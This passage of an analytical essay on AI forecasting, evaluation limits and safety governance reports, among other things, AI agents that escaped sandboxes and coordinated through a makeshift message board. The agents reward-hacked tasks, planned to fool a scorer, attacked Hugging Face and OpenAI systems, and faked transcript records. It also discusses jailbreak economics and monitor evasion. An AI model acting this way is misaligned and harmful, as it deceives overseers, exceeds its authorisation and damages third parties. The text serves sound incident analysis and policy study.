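OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a much sharper change. Cotra and Denain calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it. Only some of OpenAI's 13 models came after the break, so the steeper line depends on a few points. Mowshowitz notes that the text sample was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error, which Mowshowitz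 doubts.

OpenAI also tracks how well its AI agents do the work its researchers give them, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the results. In March 2026, agents working without human intervention completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, their completion rate rose from 13% to 35%. The October agents therefore did better on these longer tasks than the March agents had on tasks half as long. This suggests that the length of tasks agents can complete doubled in under seven months, though OpenAI can't rule out that researchers had become better at choosing what to delegate.

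### Why the figures disagree

Loss measures a model before the later stages of training, while the other figures measure the finished model. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In that time the models gained the ability to reason and to work as agents, so a planner watching only the loss would have badly underestimated their progress.

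The puzzle is reversed in 2026, when the loss fell sharply but the capability indexes showed no matching break. Three METR researchers, whose note Techkoll describes, suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, the text they write while working on a problem. The indexes measure models that are allowed to write a lot. If OpenAI's earlier gains came more from better use of output and its recent gains more from better prediction, the indexes could have risen steadily throughout. This is only a hypothesis, and METR published it as unfinished work.

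The plunge may also have a fairly ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power almost at once. This catch-up would end once OpenAI used up the backlog.

There is a similar dispute about Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores were improving about twice as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8 times) and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the change. This evidence did not come from a controlled experiment, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun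 in 2024) that Anthropic may instead have got the same benefit from reasoning models that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's scores began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025.

If the companies are catching up, growth should settle at a steady rate, but if AI is speeding up its own development, growth should keep accelerating. A few more generations of models would probably show which explanation is right, and by then a planner who had waited would have lost much of the time for preparation.

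Part of the disagreement is about how to measure capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement. Without one, whether progress appears to accelerate depends on the choice of measure. Suppose a model's true ability is 10, 20 and 30 in successive years. Progress appears to accelerate on a test that squares these values, giving 100, 400 and 900, but appears to slow down on a test that takes their square roots, giving 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5.

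METR's measure has this problem too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. It found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

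The largest gap is between benchmarks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used Epoch's index to estimate that, at the start of September, the best models could complete tasks 26.7 hours long on METR's scale with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

Naam considers several objections, including that some tasks employees delegate may be impossible. METR acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam is probably right that benchmark charts exaggerate how much of a researcher's job AI can do. The charts may be a better guide to hacking ability, since an attacker can easily check whether a break-in worked and can choose targets that suit the model.

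### The record of forecasts

Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of several AI benchmark results a year ahead. He reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the forecasters expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to reach about 13%, but it reached 50%. They expected 57% on a broad test of knowledge, and the result was 67.5%.

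The forecasters underestimated progress in capabilities but overestimated progress in robustness. They expected image classifiers to score about 70% on a test of resistance to deliberate tampering, and the result was 67%. This was a small miss on a single test, but if people generally expect capabilities to arrive later than they do and protections to arrive sooner, plans that look well timed will tend to leave a period when the capabilities exist and the protections don't.

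The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 and checked its early results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, had given it 2.3%. Their median date for it was 2035.

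Forecasts can also predict much faster progress than actually occurs. According to Naam, *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the group behind Plan A, implied that AI would by now complete tasks more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measure in their own work. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that the speed-up of AI research is several months ahead of the same scenario. Both could be right, because the scenario made predictions about several things, and they haven't advanced at the same pace.

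Before Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, one forecaster expected the best time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Opus 4.6 already reached around 12 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the forecast became hard to score seven months before it was due.

More data only partly solves the problem. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and checked how well each predicted the following six months. The best on most measures used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, but several curves that bend upward did nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't identify a precise growth rate. Nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models before those models existed. Extrapolation works well only while methods stay the same, but planners most need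 a warning when there is a sudden change.

Even a correct forecast of general progress may not show which abilities will arrive. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A health ministry needs to know when models will be able to help someone make a virus, and it can't work that out from a drop in perplexity.

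### What tests of a new model can miss

Companies and outside evaluators test new models partly because forecasts are unreliable. A test shows only what a model did with the tools, instructions and computing power that the testers gave it. METR tries different set-ups on a small group of practice tasks, then runs each main task six times and checks whether the test's limits held the model back. Someone may still find a better set-up later that lets the model do more than the test suggested. OpenAI had underestimated the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face.

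A restrictive test can also hide a trend. Epoch studied four measures in April, and all but one showed acceleration. The exception allowed a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch thinks these limits may be why the test missed the speed-up, though there was also only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Deliberate underperformance makes a dangerous ability look further away than it is, while cheating usually makes it look closer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning found many cases of cheating but helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. This is reassuring about GPT-5, but it depends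 on the model's written reasoning being reliable enough to use as evidence and on OpenAI's answers being right. METR expected extending the approach to more capable models to take considerable work.

Cheating matters most on long tasks. Metavert reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. This inflates the top of METR's curve, though a model that is good at cheating isn't necessarily less dangerous.

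Tests also become too easy. For its index of mathematics benchmarks, Epoch models the chance that an AI answers a question correctly as

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a model 2 units above the difficulty of a question has an 88% chance of answering it. At 4 units it has 98%, and at 6 units 99.8%. The first two-unit improvement adds ten percentage points and the next adds less than two, which a few faulty questions could easily obscure. Faulty questions are common enough to matter. When Epoch reached a verdict on four benchmarks in October, it called three of them flawed, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. They also report that the best models went from struggling with a difficult strategy game to winning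 over 90% of their games at its basic level within six months.

Harder tests are expensive. Having two people each attempt fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. Raising METR's limit from 16 hours to 64 would cover only two more doublings, or about eight and a half months of progress at the recent rate, and people would need four times as long to attempt each of the hardest tasks.

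This limit could make some triggers unusable. Suppose a danger begins when models can complete 64-hour tasks, and the safeguard takes eight months to build. If the time horizon doubles every 129 days, work should start when it reaches about 17 hours, which is beyond what METR can reliably measure. A cautious planner would use the fast end of METR's range, 104 days, and assume that the true horizon might be 2.3 times the measured one. Work would then have to start at a measured horizon of about 5.5 hours, which frontier models passed long ago.

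Average scores also hide large differences between skills. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

Judgement is the hardest ability to measure. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. A trend takes a long time to establish when human reviewers have to score every answer.

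Testing also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's time horizon, and it doesn't measure every model. Its summer 2026 list had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), covers public models, but a company may have been using a stronger one internally for months.

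### A test score and a laboratory result

In biology, a model's test scores can be a poor guide to its effect in the real world. Models have done very well on written questions about laboratory work, so it seemed likely that they would help beginners in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of this with 153 novices, some of whom could use AI models while the others had only the internet.

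AI made no significant difference to how many people finished the core set of tasks. About 5.2% of the AI group (roughly four people) did so, compared with 6.6% of the others (roughly five). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A later analysis of the individual tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times.

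This trial is good evidence that AI models with high scores on written tests didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about the present. The models date from the middle of that year, and at the rate METR has recently measured, the length of software tasks that AI can complete has since doubled about four times. AI may not have improved as quickly at biology, but it isn't safe to assume that it hasn't improved at all. Beginners may also have become better at using AI. Trials like this are far more realistic than benchmarks, but they take so long that their results are about old models.

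Anthropic already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for helping people make known chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for new kinds of weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests for these thresholds would detect a sudden jump in capabilities in advance.

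It seems right to doubt that warning will come early enough. The higher threshold concerns whether a model could replace one of a few hundred leading specialists. That depends heavily on scientific judgement, which tests measure least well. A result below the threshold also describes only the model Anthropic tested. It gives useful notice about the next model if progress is gradual, but a new training method could carry that model past both the warning line and the threshold at once.

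### How much notice to count on

The amount of warning depends on the danger. The table gives cautious estimates based on recent cases and on how well people can measure each ability. "Spreads" means people outside a few companies can get an ability without strong safeguards.

| Danger | Notice before a frontier model has the ability | Notice before it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced hacking | A few weeks | Four to seven months, possibly as little as two |
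| Help with known biological weapons | None left, since companies already apply this threshold | Possibly none left |
| Help with new biological weapons | None to rely on | A few months |
| Automated AI research | A few months, much of it already gone | A few months |
| Loss of control inside a company | None to rely on | Harm may come before any release |

Hacking is the easiest dangerous capability to measure, because an attack either works or it doesn't. Even so, OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after suspecting that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold. Defenders outside the company get more time, because open-weight models trail by several months in hacking. The table's figure of two months comes from these models' shorter lag in general ability, and planners who protect hospitals should probably prepare for only two months.

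For known biological weapons, the warning came in mid-2025, and open-weight models have had well over a year to catch up. The novice trial suggests that practical skill is still an obstacle, so health agencies may have more time than the table indicates. Nobody has measured how much more, particularly with current models.

Automated AI research has given more visible signs than the other dangers. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% by August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises, and Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure. Still, an official who checked this measure every six months would have seen it rise from almost nothing to about a quarter of the company's research between one review and the next. Much of the remaining evidence is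 confidential, so a government that can require companies to share it will get more notice than one that relies on public figures.

Loss of control may come without useful warning. The model could be unknown outside the company developing it, and it might behave well in every test. Companies therefore need monitoring and containment in place while they train a model, before they have any results that show whether it is dangerous.

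## Do protections keep up with capability?

Early warning helps only if people can build protections in time, and they have done so unevenly. Safeguards against misuse take far more effort to defeat than they used to, but experts still manage it. AI agents have become better at breaking out of the environments developers test them in. Outside the AI companies, models now find software flaws much faster than people fix them.

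### How long safeguards hold out against experts

AISI, which has tested frontier models since November 2023, looks for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. By its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found one in every system it tested. But its experts needed 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier, an increase Computer Weekly describes as from minutes to several hours.

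This was faster than the growth in models' hacking ability over the same period, since AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks they could complete doubled every eight months. However, the comparison makes the safeguards look better than they are, because they started from so little. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break might deter a curious novice, but a skilled attacker could break it in a working day. AISI also saw the improvement only for certain models and kinds of request. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, acknowledges that protection still varies between companies, so an attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the task.

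The benefit also depends on how quickly the developer notices a jailbreak and closes it. Suppose a jailbreak takes *H* hours to find and then works for *W* hours. A team that operates around the clock and looks for a new jailbreak whenever the old one fails has access for *W* / (*W* + *H*) of the time. The numbers below are invented.

| Time to find a jailbreak | Time until the developer closes it | Share of time with access |
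|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 week | 99.9% |
| 7 hours | 1 week | 96% |
| 7 hours | 7 hours | 50% |
| 280 hours | 1 week | 38% |

A fortyfold improvement therefore makes little difference to a determined team if the developer takes a week to respond, but a second one, to 280 hours, would make a large difference. With an open-weight model, the developer can't close the jailbreak at all.

AISI's figures are a year old. OpenAI's more recent refusal rate for Astra measures something different and can't extend the trend.

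### Whether better models are more robust

The 2024 review by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues found that only some aspects of robustness improve automatically with capability, so developers cannot rely on better models to fix the rest. AISI's results also suggest that general ability is not the main cause of stronger safeguards, since safeguards would presumably have improved more evenly if it were.

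Some weaknesses get worse. During reinforcement learning, a model sometimes learns to earn the reward in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most reward hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website, but that they have become more complex as models have improved. One agent, which had to recreate a software package, broke through the testing interface, copied the original package and received a high reward.

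OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack on Hugging Face. As training went on, agents more often searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their environment, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. Agents also increasingly sent one another unauthorised messages.

Developers can train against such habits. Astra behaved far better than the less capable Sol in OpenAI's trap tests, but that improvement followed a deliberate effort after a serious failure, so it is poor evidence that greater capability alone makes models safer.

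### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them away from the internet and one another. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability.

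The trouble had started two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent received a spreadsheet task on May 8 that depended on online files it couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to get internet access through a shared service that supplied software to the sandboxes, but it left a file there. On May 12, another agent used the service to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unofficial message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

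An OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board around that time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it could continue. The agents already had administrator access to the software service, and on July 4 they overloaded it. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. On July 8 the agents built another message board and got back onto the internet.

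Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the new board by July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to use was not exploitable. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read about ExploitGym online and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating.

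The agents then organised projects to fool the scorer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were trying to get past, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

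They got in by using login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet and exploiting flaws in the company's systems. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also targeted OpenAI's systems, and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

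Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to discover that their own agents were responsible. They told Hugging Face on July 20, nine days after the intrusion into its production systems began, and told the public on July 21.

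### Why the protections failed

OpenAI concluded that the agents' behaviour came from reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication and a readiness to adopt one another's goals. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Each of those tasks was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. Removing broken tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, would be a protection that takes little effort and no advance in alignment research.

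The sandbox failed because the agents found previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI had other protections that it wasn't using. Its public products surround a model with standing instructions, filters and automatic reviews of risky actions. In later tests on ExploitGym, the standard ChatGPT set-up reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases.

A hundredfold reduction is big, but METR says OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose that without protection, 5% of 20,000 agents, or 1,000, would attack the infrastructure. A hundredfold reduction leaves ten, and any one of them could post what it found for the other agents to use. A protection that works on almost every agent may still not be enough if the agents can communicate.

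OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons about what to do, in many of its training runs but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring with this incident in mind, so the result probably overstates how well it would work against a new kind of attack. An alert would not have been enough by itself, either. Staff received one in June, found the message board and let the run continue.

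The failure therefore had more to do with where OpenAI had applied protections and how seriously its staff took the early signs than with what protections were technically possible. A company can correct such mistakes quickly, which is encouraging. But OpenAI made them despite having more money and expertise than most organisations that will soon run agents of similar ability.

### The limits of the investigation

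The outside investigators did not assess those protections because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned fixes, according to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher. They spent six days at the company and studied activity from July 7 to July 13, which left out the message board's origins in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR says every removal that mattered to the conclusions is marked in the text.

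In a LessWrong discussion of the report, one reader said these terms were worse than those of US transport accident investigations, in which a neutral body has far more access and controls what it publishes. The criticism is fair, particularly since the investigators could not run the model responsible for most of the activity. But outsiders did read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original reasoning, and their findings corrected the common belief that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers.

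METR also had so much material to review that it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". These mostly ran on Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One of them described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the attacking agent had disguised it. METR found no sign that the omission was deliberate, but it still shows a difficulty with using AI to supervise AI, because a model may be inclined to excuse behaviour it might have engaged in itself.

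The agents had also tried to tamper with the evidence. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and more than 7% of the transcripts in the investigators' dataset contained such false records. These false records were all small, obvious tests, and the investigators saw no agent successfully alter the original transcripts. Future monitoring will need records that agents can't access.

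### Agents that follow the wrong instructions

An attacker can hide instructions in the web pages, emails and files that an agent reads as it works, which security researchers call prompt injection. A similar weakness arose on the message board without a human attacker. One agent noted that it shouldn't harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

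About 58% of the agents that used the board joined the attack. This isn't a reliable measure of how easily text misleads an agent, because these agents were already looking for a way to cheat. Some read the same messages, judged the attack unethical and refused. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but a model that ignored every instruction it found in a document would be little use as an assistant. A useful model has to judge who is entitled to ask for what, which is harder than recognising a dangerous request.

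### Other escapes, and OpenAI's changes

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. It wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. This would give safety researchers something like aviation's records of near misses, so they could learn from small escapes rather than large ones.

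By late August, OpenAI had begun to isolate its sandboxes more strictly. It required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff now have to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken.

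OpenAI has tested new monitoring on a small set of cases where a model built for long tasks had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' virtual machines for no good reason. The attempt did no harm, but it is the kind of early sign that OpenAI overlooked in May.

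The changes in August did not prevent another escape. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that on September 20 a research model found a gap in the network filtering around a restricted training environment, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) describes the stricter rule OpenAI announced in October. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that by November the company was also stopping a job automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet.

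OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, it stops the models, as a kill switch should. Deciding to intervene now takes longer than the shutdown. Staff have half an hour to assess an alert, and in that time agents would send almost 300 messages at the average rate during the July attack. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. False alarms would then interrupt expensive research, but restarting a training run is much easier than undoing a break-in.

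A participant in the LessWrong discussion raised a problem that faster shutdowns don't solve. One employee may receive alerts about thousands of agents, with AI-written summaries instead of full transcripts, and the agents may be working together in ways that no single transcript reveals. Monitoring the traffic between agents would help more than monitoring each agent more closely.

### More flaws found than fixed

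The best evidence on systems other than AI comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partner organisations had used the model to find ten thousand serious flaws by late May 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 more organisations in June.

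Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model found 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity, according to an excerpt in skybrian-links' *Project Glasswing* (2026). These are the model's own estimates, so someone still has to check them. Much of that work falls to the maintainers who look after each piece of software, often as volunteers.

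By November, repairs were far behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, a security firm, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of the reported flaws therefore had a recorded fix. If those 217 repairs took six months, the rest would take about 11 years at the same rate, even with no new reports. The real delay should be shorter, because many reports were probably recent and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without updating the ledger.

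The surge extends well beyond Glasswing. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number they exploit has grown with the total, to about 1,400 from fewer than 700 in 2025 if the same share applied then. System owners can't know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

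Most of the newly recorded flaws were presumably in the software already, so a higher count doesn't mean that software has become worse. Finding a flaw also gives defenders a chance to remove it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. The window closes as open-weight models catch up, and any flaw still unpatched by then is more dangerous than it was before AI made flaws easier to find.

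Better models will speed up only some of the repair work. Suppose a repair takes 1 day to find the flaw, 5 days to verify it, 4 days to write and test a fix, and 30 days for users to install it. If AI cut the time for finding the flaw and for writing and testing the fix to zero, the process would take 35 days instead of 40. Installing updates automatically within 5 days would save 25 days, while all the other steps together take only 10.

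### A weakness found before anyone relied on it

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. It was designed to resist attacks by quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and one researcher then found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours of the model's time and cost about $100,000.

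Halving a key's strength makes it far more than twice as easy to break, because cryptographers measure strength in bits and each additional bit doubles the work of an attack. A key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to break, while one with 64 bits takes about 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so there were no devices to update or customers to warn. The same discovery ten years later might have required millions of replacements. This illustrates Collingridge's argument and is the strongest case for testing protections with new models before people adopt them. However, a model's failure to find a weakness doesn't prove a scheme safe, since the next model may be better.

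### The slowest step

Protections keep up best where AI can do the work and a developer can apply the result centrally, and they fall behind where many separate people have to act. The table lists the most likely bottleneck in each area, including the hospital and vaccine examples from earlier sections.

| Area | What better models can speed up | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | Searching for jailbreaks and screening requests | Noticing a new jailbreak in use and closing it |
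| Containing AI agents | Attacking sandboxes in tests and reading agents' reasoning | Deciding that an alert justifies stopping the work |
| Widely used software | Finding flaws and drafting fixes | Verifying reports and installing fixes |
| New cryptography | Finding weaknesses before adoption | Replacing a scheme that is already in use |
| Hospital computers | Listing equipment and finding weak points | Paying for new machines and fitting them without closing wards |
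| Vaccines | Designing candidates | Clinical trials and building factories |

Money would help most with software and hospitals. Anthropic's original announcement of Glasswing listed a price of $125 per million output tokens (the small pieces of text a model produces), so writing a 2,000-token report on a flaw would cost 25 cents. Finding the flaw costs more, but a maintainer may then need hours to check the report and may not be paid for them. A company that can afford to find thousands of flaws in other people's software can reasonably pay for some of the repairs too.

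For AI agents, the shortage is more of authority than of information. OpenAI's staff had enough information to stop a run in June, but the company's rules didn't require them to. New rules on who can stop and restart a run would cost almost nothing compared with training a frontier model, but the company must accept that false alarms will sometimes interrupt important work.

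## Do plans hold under competition?

A company is most tempted to relax its safety rules when a rival is close behind. Since 2023, AI companies have weakened several of their written promises to stop work. Yet in 2026, two of the companies stopped some of their work.

### How the promises to pause changed

Anthropic made the clearest promise. In September 2023 it wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capability outpaced its safeguards, a line quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to GovAI, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

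In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception, which had previously applied only if a rival was on the verge of catastrophe. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

The changelog in Anthropic's policy lists smaller retreats. In March 2025 the company withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it decided that its third level of protection didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this. That is a fair argument, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it activated the third level and had to meet that standard.

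In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, mainly because it feared that less careful rivals would carry on and set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

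Anthropic had two other reasons for changing its policy that had less to do with rivals. It had found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible". GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a very expensive pause.

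GovAI's researchers had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer honesty to a promise it wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also gives the company credit for breaking its commitment openly. Others felt misled, and a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, says that Anthropic employees had insisted more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments. Other planners can't rely on a promise that a company withdraws when it might start to constrain the company, even if the company does so openly.

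In exchange, Anthropic introduced the risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, and promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. In July, however, the company cut the required audience for the full reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees.

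OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and in April 2025 added an exception for cases where a rival has released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To use it, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, say publicly what it is doing, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. All three companies have therefore made some protections depend on their rivals' conduct, and each could point to the others' exceptions to justify using its own.

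OpenAI has also moved in the other direction. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The 2025 framework mostly imposed requirements before release. But these are early guidelines, and the company is still working on a framework to formalize them.

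### What the companies stopped in 2026

| Decision | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, the largest planned run, and Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for outside developers |
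| OpenAI, late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on other models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November |
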